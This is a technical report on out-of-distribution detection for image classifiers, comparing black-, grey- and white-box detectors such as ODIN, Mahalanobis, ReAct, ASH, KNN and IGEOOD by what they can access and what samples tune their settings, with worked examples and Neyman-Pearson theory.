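# Grey-Box and White-Box Out-of-Distribution Detection: Tuning with Real Outliers, with Adversarial Samples or with Neither

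## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the two kinds of access a detector may have

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different source than its training data. For example, an image classifier built to distinguish ten kinds of animals and vehicles may receive a photograph of a house number or a frame of pure camera noise. Researchers call such inputs OOD samples or outliers, and call inputs from the training source in-distribution data. A detector is a program that runs alongside the model and flags outliers, so that a person or a backup system can step in before anyone acts on a meaningless answer. Researchers have tested detectors mainly on image classification. Detectors are usually post-hoc, meaning that they are added to a trained model without retraining it.

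### Why a classifier does not answer "none of these"

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, gave several popular image networks pictures unlike anything in ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs the networks were trained on. One of the pictures was random noise. An ImageNet network typically assigns a high probability to some arbitrary class when given such a picture. They compare this to a phone assistant set to English, which turns a remark in another language into an English sentence that mostly doesn't resemble what was said.

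Part of the cause lies in the last step of the computation. For each class the network produces a number, the logit, and a function named softmax turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The class probabilities always add up to 1, so none is left for an input that belongs to no known class. They also depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 9 and 3 give the top class a probability of 99.75%, and so do logits of 1 and −5, even if the lower pair reflects weak evidence for both classes.

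Shafaei and colleagues reject the seemingly obvious fix of adding a "none" class. They argue that someone would have to decide whether the class covers every possible pattern of pixels or only natural images, that a finite training set could hardly capture its variety, and that the model would have to grow much more complex to represent it.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a mathematical result about ReLU networks, a common type that divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. When an input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From that point the gaps between the logits grow without limit, and the top softmax probability tends to 1. Under a very mild condition on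 the network, this happens for almost every starting input.

The theorem does not directly cover images, as its authors point out, because pixel values are bounded. They therefore tested noise images, scaling them up until a classifier reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, ships and birds), the median scaling factor needed was 8.1. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, the network still gave 99.9% of them more than 95% confidence. Real photographs produced a milder effect. The same network's average top probability was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. A detector can use this drop, but 0.80 is still high for images that belong to none of the ten classes.

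### Score, threshold and the numbers researchers report

A detector scores each input and compares the score with a threshold. By the usual convention, a high score means the input is familiar, so the detector accepts inputs above the threshold and flags the others. The simplest score is the top softmax probability, a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, introduced ODIN, which rescales the softmax and slightly alters the image before applying the same rule.

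Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so researchers fix one and report the other. In-distribution inputs count as positives, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of them that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of outliers that it flags. TNR at 95% TPR is the share of outliers flagged when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Many papers instead report FPR95, the share of outliers accepted at that threshold, which equals 100% minus the TNR.

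AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outlier. It does not require a threshold. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar images and 10 outliers. Eighteen of the familiar images score 0.90 or more, one scores 0.70 and one 0.40. Six outliers score 0.30, two score 0.60 and two score 0.80. To accept 19 of the 20 familiar images, which is 95%, the threshold must be just below 0.70. The detector then flags eight of the ten outliers, so TNR at 95% TPR is 80% and FPR95 is 20%. AUROC is the share of the 200 pairs of one familiar image and one outlier in which the familiar image has the higher score, which is 180 + 8 + 6 = 194 pairs, or 97%.

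If the image that scored 0.70 had scored 0.85 instead, the threshold could rise above 0.80 and the detector would catch every outlier. TNR would rise from 80% to 100%, but AUROC only from 97% to 98%. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most outliers at its working threshold. For example, in the CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues, top softmax probability separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 85% but an FPR95 of 78%.

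These figures do not depend on how common outliers are, although their frequency matters a great deal in practice. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a detector with a TNR of 80% at 95% TPR will raise, on average, about 50 false alarms and 0.8 correct alarms per thousand inputs.

Softmax confidence detects outliers better than the theorem about distant inputs might suggest. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) reported an AUROC of 75% to 99% across image datasets and network designs, and found that methods built to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. Softmax confidence flags an input only if its final-layer features fall close to a boundary between classes. Excessive confidence far from the training data was a smaller problem than outliers whose final-layer features overlap with those of training images. No score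 computed from the final layer alone can distinguish inputs that have the same features there, which is one reason to give a detector access to the rest of the network.

### What the detector may read

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, a paper that introduced a detector of the same name, sort detectors by how much of the model they use:

- A black-box detector has the model's outputs only, meaning the logits or the softmax probabilities.
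- A grey-box detector also computes its score from the softmax outputs, but may use the network's parameters to obtain gradients with respect to the input. These show how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score, and the detector shifts the test image slightly in that direction before scoring it.
- A white-box detector may read the outputs of all the intermediate layers as well.

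Customers who use a model through a remote interface normally have only black-box access to it. Lee, Byun and colleagues (2024) designed a detector called MixDiff for this situation in *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments*. MixDiff alters the incoming sample and a similar in-distribution sample in the same way, then compares how the model's outputs change, so it needs no access to the model's parameters or activations.

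Grey-box is an odder category because anyone who can compute the gradients usually has the network's weights and could read its layers too. Researchers more often impose the restriction to compare methods than because the deployment requires it. The gradient helps somewhat. Gomes and colleagues ran ODIN with and without its gradient-based image-shifting step, tuning both versions on the same outliers. Averaged over six combinations of network and training set, TNR at 95% TPR was 55.8% with the step and 50.3% without it.

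The argument for white-box access is that a network's earlier layers retain information useful for detecting outliers. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest training class. They computed this distance at several depths of a CIFAR-10 network and found that the earlier layers often separated outliers better than the final features did.

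The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box have different meanings in different fields. In work on detecting fabricated statements by language models, *OpenHalDet* (2026) counts a detector as grey-box if it uses token probabilities but no hidden states. Gomes and colleagues would call that black-box, since probabilities are outputs. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) also uses black-box for an interface that returns a few log-probabilities per token. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) classes access to gradients as white-box, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) allows a grey-box model to expose some of its embeddings. All four use the terms to describe access to the model, but they define the categories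 differently. From here on, this report uses the terms as Gomes and colleagues define them.

### Which samples were available for tuning

Choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs takes in-distribution data and nothing else. Most detectors have further settings, however, such as a weight for each layer or a level at which to clip large activations. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, observe that the performance of nearly all modern detectors depends critically on one or more of these. Someone has to pick the values before the test, usually by trying them on familiar inputs and on some set of negative samples. What that set contains defines the tuning regime:

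- Same-source outliers come from the dataset on which the detector is then tested. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, chose ODIN's settings on those and tested on the remainder.
- Other-source outliers come from a dataset that plays no part in the test. Gomes and colleagues used iSUN, a set of scene photographs, in this way for their black-box and grey-box detectors.
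- Adversarial samples are training-type inputs changed slightly, along the model's gradient, so that the model errs. Lee and colleagues tried them with the Mahalanobis detector because a practitioner may have no real outliers to hand.
- Simulated outliers are stand-ins that require no outlier dataset. Noise images are one kind. Another is a class of training images that developers leave out when they train a copy of the network, which is the approach Mondal and colleagues propose.
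- In-distribution data alone means no negative samples of any kind. The settings follow from statistics of familiar data, or there are none to choose. Sastry and Oore's 2020 detector belongs here: it uses Gram matrices, which are tables of correlations between features, to compare an input with the training set.

A detector tuned and tested on outliers from the same dataset may be good at separating that dataset from the familiar one but poor at detecting other outliers. To test for this, Shafaei and colleagues used one familiar dataset, a second dataset of outliers for tuning, and a third of different outliers for testing. Across 308 such triplets, they found that the usual two-dataset evaluation overstated how well detectors perform.

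A single benchmark can involve both same-source and other-source tuning. According to Mondal and colleagues, the OpenOOD benchmark tunes detectors for CIFAR models on images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. TinyImageNet is also one of the six outlier datasets in the CIFAR test, so the tuning is same-source for that dataset and other-source for the other five.

### How the two questions get mixed up

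"Grey-box" and "white-box" describe what a detector can access, but people often use the terms to describe which samples were available for tuning. The *IGEOOD* experiments show how this confusion can arise. Gomes and colleagues tuned their grey-box detectors on real outliers from iSUN, and their white-box detectors either on 1,000 real outliers from the test dataset itself or on adversarial samples. The grey-box and white-box results in that paper therefore differ in both access and tuning samples.

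A white-box detector can be tuned with less knowledge of outliers than a grey-box one. The grey-box version of IGEOOD, tuned on real outliers, had an average TNR of 54.9%, while the white-box version, tuned only on adversarial samples, reached 79.5%. Gomes and colleagues caution that tuning practice differs between papers and that comparisons should allow for this.

An earlier experiment by Lee and colleagues varied access and tuning samples separately. They tuned ODIN, which is grey-box, and the Mahalanobis detector, which is white-box, once on real, same-source outliers and once on adversarial samples. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the outliers, ODIN's TNR was 86.6% after tuning on real outliers and 40.3% after tuning on adversarial samples. The Mahalanobis detector's TNR was 96.4% and 75.8%. Here, the grey-box detector tuned on real outliers beat the white-box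 detector tuned on adversarial samples. The white-box detector won that comparison in 15 of the 18 combinations of network, training set and outlier set, and the three exceptions all had house numbers as the outliers. Access and tuning samples both affect the results, so a description of an experiment should state both.

The grid below separates them, with one example for each combination. Three of its detectors are new: the energy score combines all the logits into one number, ReAct clips unusually large activations in the layer before the last, and VRA reshapes activations using three settings.

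| Samples available for tuning | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source outliers | – | ODIN, in Liang and colleagues | Mahalanobis, in Lee and colleagues |
| Other-source outliers | ODIN without the image shift, on iSUN, in Gomes and colleagues | ODIN on iSUN, in Gomes and colleagues | ReAct tuned on TinyImageNet and tested on SVHN, in Mondal and colleagues |
| Adversarial samples | – | ODIN, in Lee and colleagues | IGEOOD, in Gomes and colleagues |
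| Simulated outliers | Energy score on noise images, in Gomes and colleagues | ODIN on noise images, in Gomes and colleagues | VRA on left-out classes, in Mondal and colleagues |
| In-distribution data alone | Top softmax probability | Hsu and colleagues' 2020 variant of ODIN | Gram matrices |

The labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" are applied loosely. For example, *IGEOOD* describes the ODIN variant by Hsu and colleagues among the black-box and grey-box methods, as a version that needs no outliers for tuning, but later lists its results in a comparison of white-box methods.

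The two dashes have different explanations. A user can tune a black-box score on same-source outliers, but the standard way of making adversarial samples uses the model's gradient, which a user who receives only outputs cannot compute. The kind of access a user has therefore limits the options for tuning.

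## What is adjusted in a detector

Some numbers in a detector, such as the average features of each class, are computed directly from the training data, and outliers do not affect them. Others are settings, which developers usually tune on negative samples. Setting the threshold requires only familiar data, so the counts of settings below exclude it.

### Scores with only a threshold

The top softmax probability has no settings to tune, but its threshold has to come from data because the score is a poor guide to the chance that the classifier is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher, so the AUROC was 90%. A threshold picked by intuition, such as 50%, would have accepted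 most of the noise.

The energy score replaces the top probability with a single number computed from all the logits:

score(x) = log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Unlike softmax, the energy score also depends on how large the logits are. Logits of 9 and 3 have an energy score of about 9.0, and logits of 1 and −5 have a score of about 1.0, although softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities.

The energy score has an adjustable setting in some papers but not in others. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) use the formula unchanged and describe it as free of settings. Gomes and colleagues divide the logits by a temperature T before applying the formula, then multiply its output by T. They tuned T on outliers, and the best values for black-box use ranged from 1 to 5.4 across their six combinations of network and training set.

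### One setting: ReAct, ASH and KNN

ReAct works on the layer before the last, whose outputs, or activations, determine the logits. Outliers tend to produce a few unusually large activations there, and these can make the network overconfident. ReAct caps every activation h_i at a level c:

h̄_i = min(h_i, c)

The last layer then computes the logits from the capped values, and the energy score does the rest.

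Sun and colleagues choose a percentile p, then set c to the value that p% of the activations on in-distribution data fall below. Choosing p requires negative samples, but computing c from p requires only in-distribution data. For ImageNet, they tried seven percentiles on images of Gaussian noise and kept the 90th. On four datasets of real outliers, a ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 58.4% without clipping and 31.4% with c at the 90th percentile. With c at the 65th percentile, the average rose to 74.6%, which is worse than without clipping.

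ASH removes small activations instead. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take the p-th percentile of the input's own activations and set everything below it to zero. They offer three treatments for the activations that remain:

- ASH-P leaves them as they are.
- ASH-B replaces each of them with s/n, where s is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number that remain.
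- ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(s/s′), where s′ is the sum after pruning.

Suppose the activations are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and ASH removes the lower half. ASH-P then outputs 4, 3, 0 and 0, while ASH-B outputs 5, 5, 0 and 0. ASH-S multiplies the two remaining values by exp(10/7), or about 4.2, so they become roughly 16.7 and 12.5.

Most of the benefit comes from this second step. In the same ImageNet test with a ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 50.3% for ASH-P, 22.7% for ASH-B and 22.8% for ASH-S. ASH computes the percentile from each input separately, so it needs no statistics from the training data, and p is the only number to choose. The best p on ImageNet was 65 for ASH-B and 90 for ASH-S, while on CIFAR-10 it was 95 for both.

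KNN, short for k-nearest neighbours, leaves the activations alone and compares them with those of the training images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale each feature vector h(x) to length 1, giving z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖. The score is the negative distance to the k-th closest training image:

score(x) = −‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 1, a single odd training image near an outlier is enough to make the outlier look familiar. A larger k requires several training images nearby, but if k exceeds the number of images in a class, the k nearest neighbours of even a familiar input will include images from other classes.

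Sun and colleagues call KNN "OOD-agnostic" because its threshold comes from in-distribution data alone, but they chose k separately. They selected it from ten values between 1 and 5,000 using a validation method from a 2019 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which gave 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

### ODIN: a temperature and a perturbation

ODIN keeps the top softmax probability as its score and adds two settings. The first is a temperature T, which divides the logits:

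S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i/T) / (exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T))

Raising T flattens the probabilities of every input, and it can affect detection because it can change how inputs rank by their top probability. For example, one input might have logits 6, 0 and 0, and another 12, 7 and −10. At T = 1, the first has the higher top probability, 99.5% against 99.3%, because the result depends mainly on the gap between the top two logits. At T = 1,000, the second has the higher top probability, 33.6% against 33.5%. At such temperatures, the ranking depends on the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others, which is 12 for the first input and 27 for the second.

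The second setting, ε, is the size of the image shift:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S_max(x; T))

Here the gradient ∇ₓ points towards a higher top probability. Computing it needs no label, since it uses the class the network predicts. The final score is the top probability of the shifted image x̃. The step helps if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of outliers, and Liang and colleagues observed that it does.

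The original method uses outliers as well as in-distribution data to choose both settings, the temperature T and ε. Liang and colleagues tried 210 combinations of ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. For each outlier dataset, they kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on the 1,000 held-out images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped TinyImageNet images as outliers, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0012 reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to about 4.3%.

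### Three and seven settings: VRA and PLF

VRA combines ideas from ReAct and ASH. It removes low activations, raises those in the middle and caps the high ones:

- h becomes 0 if h < a
- h becomes h + γ if a ≤ h ≤ b
- h becomes b if h > b

With a = 0 and γ = 0, this is ReAct, since activations in that layer are normally not negative. Mondal and colleagues express a and b as percentiles of the in-distribution activations, as in ReAct. The training data determines the activation level at each percentile, but not which percentiles to use or how large γ should be.

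PLF, from a 2025 paper by Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi, is more general. It passes each activation through a function made of three straight segments. The function has seven settings. Two fix the breakpoints, again as percentiles of familiar data but of absolute values, two are slopes, and three fix the heights of the segments. The second slope can range from −5 to 5, so a larger activation may produce a smaller output over part of the range. Both VRA and PLF pass the reshaped activations to the last layer and use the energy score.

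More settings make the search harder. Trying every combination of ten values per setting would take 1,000 trials for VRA and ten million for PLF. Mondal and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation to search for the settings with the highest AUROC on the tuning samples. This method uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose the next combination to try.

### A distance at every layer: the Mahalanobis detector

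Lee and colleagues describe the training images of each class as a cloud of points in the space of the network's features. The cloud for class c has a centre μ_c, the average feature vector of that class. All classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely each feature varies around its class average and how the features vary together. If f(x) is the feature vector of an input, its score is

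M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, so it is never above zero, and values close to zero mean a familiar input. The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each departure from the class mean according to the usual spread. If two features vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, a departure of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first feature and 16 in the second.

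The shared covariance has a theoretical motive. If the features of every class followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues take this as a reason to expect such features in a softmax classifier. However, the softmax form does not imply Gaussian features, and Sun and colleagues, in the KNN paper, found that the features of each class failed a test for a Gaussian distribution. A poor fit may weaken the score, but estimating μ_c and Σ still requires no outliers.

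Lee and colleagues then make two additions that do require negative samples. One is an image shift like ODIN's, which raises M instead of the softmax probability:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ M(x))

The other is to compute a separate score M_ℓ at several depths of the network, each with its own class means, covariance and image shift. At each depth they average every feature map over the positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel. The final score is a weighted sum:

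score(x) = α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_L M_L

Lee and colleagues measured what each part contributes, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers:

| Version of the Mahalanobis detector | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|
| Final features only, no image shift | 54.5% |
| Final features with image shift | 92.3% |
| Several layers, no image shift | 91.5% |
| Several layers with image shift | 96.4% |

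The version of the detector in the first row uses only in-distribution data. It improves on the 32.5% achieved by the top softmax probability, but most of the full detector's advantage comes from parts that Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 images of house numbers. Adding either part alone gives most of the gain.

### How logistic regression sets the layer weights

Choosing the weights α_ℓ by trying every combination would be slow, so Lee and colleagues fit them with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several numbers. The procedure for a given ε is as follows:

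1. Collect 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 negative samples.
2. Run each image through the network and record its scores M₁, …, M_L. This gives 2,000 rows with one column per layer.
3. Label each familiar image 1 and each negative sample 0.
4. Find the weights, and a constant b, that best predict the labels from the scores.

The prediction has the form

P(familiar) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + α₁M₁ + … + α_L M_L)))

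Outliers and adversarial samples both get the label 0. To tune on adversarial samples, Lee and colleagues substitute them for the outliers and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. They choose ε on the same validation set by cross-validation, fitting the weights on one part of the data and checking them on another.

If one layer's score M_ℓ rises by 1 while the others stay fixed, the odds that the input is familiar are multiplied by exp(α_ℓ), where α_ℓ is that layer's weight. A layer with a weight of zero adds nothing to what the others provide. The size of a weight also depends on the units of its layer's score, so a large weight does not by itself indicate an important layer. Changing the constant b or multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not affect the ranking of inputs.

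The fitted weights can be negative, even though a higher score at any layer should mean a more familiar input. Gomes and colleagues report weights of 1.0, −3.6 and −0.13 for the Mahalanobis scores from three blocks of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the negative samples. Lee and colleagues had expected ineffective layers to get weights near zero.

Gomes and colleagues do not explain the scale of these three weights, but the first is exactly 1.0, which suggests that they divided all three by it. If the original first weight was negative, the division reversed every sign. Either way, the weights of the first two blocks have opposite signs, so one of them was originally negative. At that block, the detector treats an image as more familiar the farther it is from the training classes.

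A small invented example shows how this can be useful. Two familiar images and two outliers have these scores:

| Image | M₁ | M₂ | M₁ − M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, ordinary contrast | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Familiar, high contrast | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Outlier, ordinary contrast | −14 | −10 | −4 |
| Outlier, high contrast | −24 | −20 | −4 |

The second layer cannot separate familiar images from outliers alone, because its scores are the same for both. The first layer is not enough either, because the ordinary outlier scores higher than the high-contrast familiar image. The second layer measures contrast, which also affects the first layer's score. Giving the second layer a negative weight subtracts that effect and separates the groups perfectly.

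Detectors can also use this kind of subtraction without negative samples. According to Gomes and colleagues, a 2021 variant by Ren and colleagues fits an additional Gaussian to the whole training set and subtracts the distance to it, which reduces the influence of features that familiar images and outliers share.

Unlike a built-in subtraction, a fitted negative weight may fail on outliers from sources not used in the fitting. The regression produced −3.6 because that weight helped with house numbers. If the signs are as printed, an outlier from another source that lies far from every class at the second block would score higher because of that distance, and the detector might accept it.

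### IGEOOD: distances over logits and layers

IGEOOD has the same overall structure as the Mahalanobis detector but uses the Fisher-Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two sets of class probabilities q and q′ the formula is

d(q, q′) = 2 arccos(√(q₁q′₁) + … + √(q_K q′_K))

The distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and π when no class has a nonzero probability in both. Gomes and colleagues compute a typical output, or centroid, for each class from the training images. They then add up the distances from the input's softmax output to all the centroids and call the sum FR₀.

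A high sum indicates a familiar input, even though it is a sum of distances. Suppose there are ten classes and each centroid puts nearly all its probability on its own class. A confident output is about 0 from one centroid and π from the other nine, for a total of 28.3. An output that spreads its probability evenly is about 2.5 from every centroid, for a total of 25.0.

At the intermediate layers, IGEOOD treats each feature as an independent Gaussian with a class average μ and a standard deviation σ that all classes share. The general formula for the distance between two Gaussians is long, but when both have the same σ it reduces to

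ρ = 2√2 · arcsinh(|f − μ| / (2√2 σ))

where f is the input's value for that feature. The layer's score FR_ℓ is the square root of the sum of ρ² over all features, taken for the nearest class. For small departures ρ is nearly the number of standard deviations, as in a Mahalanobis distance. For large ones it grows much more slowly: departures of 1, 10 and 100 standard deviations give about 1.0, 5.6 and 12.0. One extreme feature therefore has less influence on the total.

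Treating features as independent discards their correlations, but it also avoids inverting the full covariance matrix, which can magnify rounding errors. The condition number indicates how severe this magnification can be. In the first of four layers of a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, it was 28 billion for the full matrix and about 1,000 for the version without correlations.

The white-box score combines everything:

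FR(x) = α₀FR₀ + α₁FR₁ + … + α_L FR_L

Logistic regression again sets the weights. For the DenseNet and house numbers described above, without the logits, the weights of the three blocks were 1.0, 1.3 and 1.2, so here all three count in the same direction. The softmax temperature and the size ε of the image shift also have to be chosen. An extended version, IGEOOD+, adds statistics of the outliers.

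Some of these settings may be unnecessary for a particular network. Setting ε to zero, for example, removes the image shift. When Gomes and colleagues tuned the white-box detectors on adversarial samples, zero was the best ε for the Mahalanobis detector in three of six combinations of network and training set, and for IGEOOD in four.

### Counting the settings

The number of layer weights depends on the network. Gomes and colleagues use four layers of a DenseNet and five of a ResNet, so the Mahalanobis detector has five or six settings and white-box IGEOOD has seven or eight. PLF has about as many settings but uses only one layer. ReAct, ASH, KNN and VRA also use a single layer and need no gradients, but they count as white-box because that layer is inside the network.

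The table leaves out non-numerical choices, such as which layer to read or which version of ASH to use, although these can affect the results too. It also omits Gram matrices and Generalized ODIN (Hsu and colleagues), two methods designed to avoid tuning on outliers.

| Detector | Access | Settings | Computed from in-distribution data | Chosen with negative samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | Black-box | 0 | Threshold only | Nothing |
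| Energy score | Black-box | 0, or 1 with a temperature | Threshold only | T, if used |
| ReAct | White-box | 1 | Activation level at a given percentile | Percentile |
| ASH | White-box | 1 | Threshold only | Percentile |
| KNN | White-box | 1 | Stored training features | k |
| ODIN | Grey-box | 2 | Threshold only | T, ε |
| VRA | White-box | 3 | Activation levels at given percentiles | Two percentiles, γ |
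| Mahalanobis | White-box | 5 or 6 | Class means and covariance at each layer | ε, layer weights |
| PLF | White-box | 7 | Breakpoints at given percentiles | Two percentiles, two slopes, three heights |
| IGEOOD | White-box | 7 or 8 | Centroids, class means and standard deviations | T, ε, weights for the logits and layers |

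## What outlier samples can add in principle

Outlier samples can improve a detector because the best way to separate two kinds of input depends on both kinds. A developer who knew both distributions exactly could build the best possible detector using a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933.

### The likelihood ratio

Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x, meaning how tightly they cluster there, and let p_out(x) be the density of outliers. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

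score(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x)

The detector flags inputs whose ratio falls below a threshold, which the developer sets so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs flags more of the outliers.

To see why, suppose the rule is changed to accept a region A that it used to flag and to flag a region B that it used to accept, where A and B contain equal shares of in-distribution inputs. The ratio is below the threshold throughout A and above it throughout B, so A contains more outliers than B, and the new rule detects fewer outliers than the old one.

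Here x stands for whatever the detector reads, so no number of outlier samples can separate inputs for which it reads the same values.

In practice, developers have to estimate both densities or their ratio. With equal numbers of familiar and negative samples, the logistic regression that Lee and colleagues use for the Mahalanobis detector estimates the logarithm of the ratio, but only as a weighted sum of layer scores. A developer without negative samples has to replace p_out with an assumption.

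### A worked example

Suppose each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs follow N(0,1), a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the tuning outliers follow N(3,1). The likelihood ratio is

p_in(x) / p_out(x) = exp(−x²/2) / exp(−(x − 3)²/2) = exp(4.5 − 3x)

This falls steadily as x rises, so the best rule flags every x above some cutoff. For 95% acceptance the cutoff is 1.645, because 5% of N(0,1) lies above it. An outlier equals 3 plus standard Gaussian noise, so it exceeds 1.645 whenever the noise exceeds −1.355, which happens 91.2% of the time.

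Now suppose that the outliers encountered in use come from N(−3,1) instead. They are just as far from the training data, but the rule flags them only when the noise exceeds 4.645, so it catches about two in a million.

A developer who doesn't know which side the outliers will fall on can flag the inputs with the lowest in-distribution density, which lie in both tails. At 95% acceptance, this rule flags x below −1.96 or above 1.96 and catches 85.1% of outliers, whichever side they fall on.

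Tuning on N(3,1) therefore gains 6 percentage points if the outliers match and loses 85 if they fall on the other side. The developer would need to be at least 93% sure of the side for the tuned rule to catch more outliers on average. If outliers are equally common on both sides, the likelihood ratio leads to the two-sided rule, and outlier samples add nothing.

The gain is small in this one-dimensional example because an outlier can differ in only two directions. Suppose each input has 100 independent features, all following N(0,1), and the outliers have one feature shifted by 3. A developer who knows which feature it is can still catch 91.2% of the outliers. A natural rule for a developer who doesn't know is to flag inputs whose sum of squared features exceeds 124.3, which accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. This rule catches only about 16% of the outliers, because random variation in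 the other 99 features hides the shift. Images and network activations have many dimensions, so outlier samples may help much more with them.

### Tuning on stand-ins

Adversarial samples, simulated outliers and other-source outliers all stand in for the outliers a detector will encounter. The table shows the best rule for each of several stand-ins in the one-dimensional example, and how well that rule detects outliers from each side.

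| Tuning samples | Inputs flagged | Caught from N(3,1) | Caught from N(−3,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(3,1) | x > 1.645 | 91.2% | 0.0002% |
| N(1,1) | x > 1.645 | 91.2% | 0.0002% |
| N(0,9) | x < −1.96 or x > 1.96 | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| N(−3,1) | x < −1.645 | 0.0002% | 91.2% |
| None, flagging low density | x < −1.96 or x > 1.96 | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Samples from N(0,9) have the same centre as the training data but three times the spread. The likelihood ratio is 3 exp(−4x²/9), which depends only on the distance from zero, so tuning with these samples gives the two-sided rule again. Tuning with samples from N(−3,1) gives a rule that misses nearly all the real outliers if those come from N(3,1), which is far worse than using no outlier samples.

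Tuning on samples from N(1,1) gives the ideal rule for detecting samples from N(3,1), even though the N(1,1) samples overlap heavily with the training data. That rule detects only 26% of the N(1,1) samples, so a low detection rate on the tuning set does not show that tuning has failed.

*Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (Kalan and Kpotufe, 2023) shows that if the stand-ins' likelihood ratio orders inputs the same way as the real outliers' ratio, the best rule for the stand-ins is also the best rule for the real outliers, at every acceptance rate. The basic version of the result assumes that the training data, the stand-ins and the real outliers can all occur in the same regions. Without that assumption, the stand-ins may not determine the decision where real outliers appear. The paper handles that case by considering only rules that flag every input the in-distribution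 source could not produce.

That restriction is sensible, but a likelihood ratio can still lead to odd decisions far from the data. If the tuning outliers follow the narrower Gaussian N(3,0.25), the best rule flags only inputs between 1.645 and 6.355. It accepts x = 10 because N(0,1) has a higher density there than the outlier distribution, though both densities are tiny.

The speed of learning also matters. Two sets of stand-ins can share the same ideal rule, but a detector learns it faster from the set with more samples near the rule's boundary. Kalan and Kpotufe prove limits on this speed and show that a procedure can nearly reach them even when it is unknown how well the stand-ins match real outliers. The procedure compares the best rule for each kind of sample on real outliers, so it needs some real outliers to detect a mismatch. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*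 (2025) develops a practical algorithm for the same problem.

The detector must also be able to express the rule that best fits the samples. A logistic regression whose only input is x would give x a weight near zero after tuning on N(0,9), because the two groups have the same mean. With x² as the input instead, it would learn the two-sided rule.

### No score works against every outlier

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider a detector that knows the in-distribution density exactly and nothing about the outliers. They prove that, whatever score the detector uses, there is an outlier distribution, different from the in-distribution one, on which it is no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 50% and 5% of the outliers flagged at 95% TPR.

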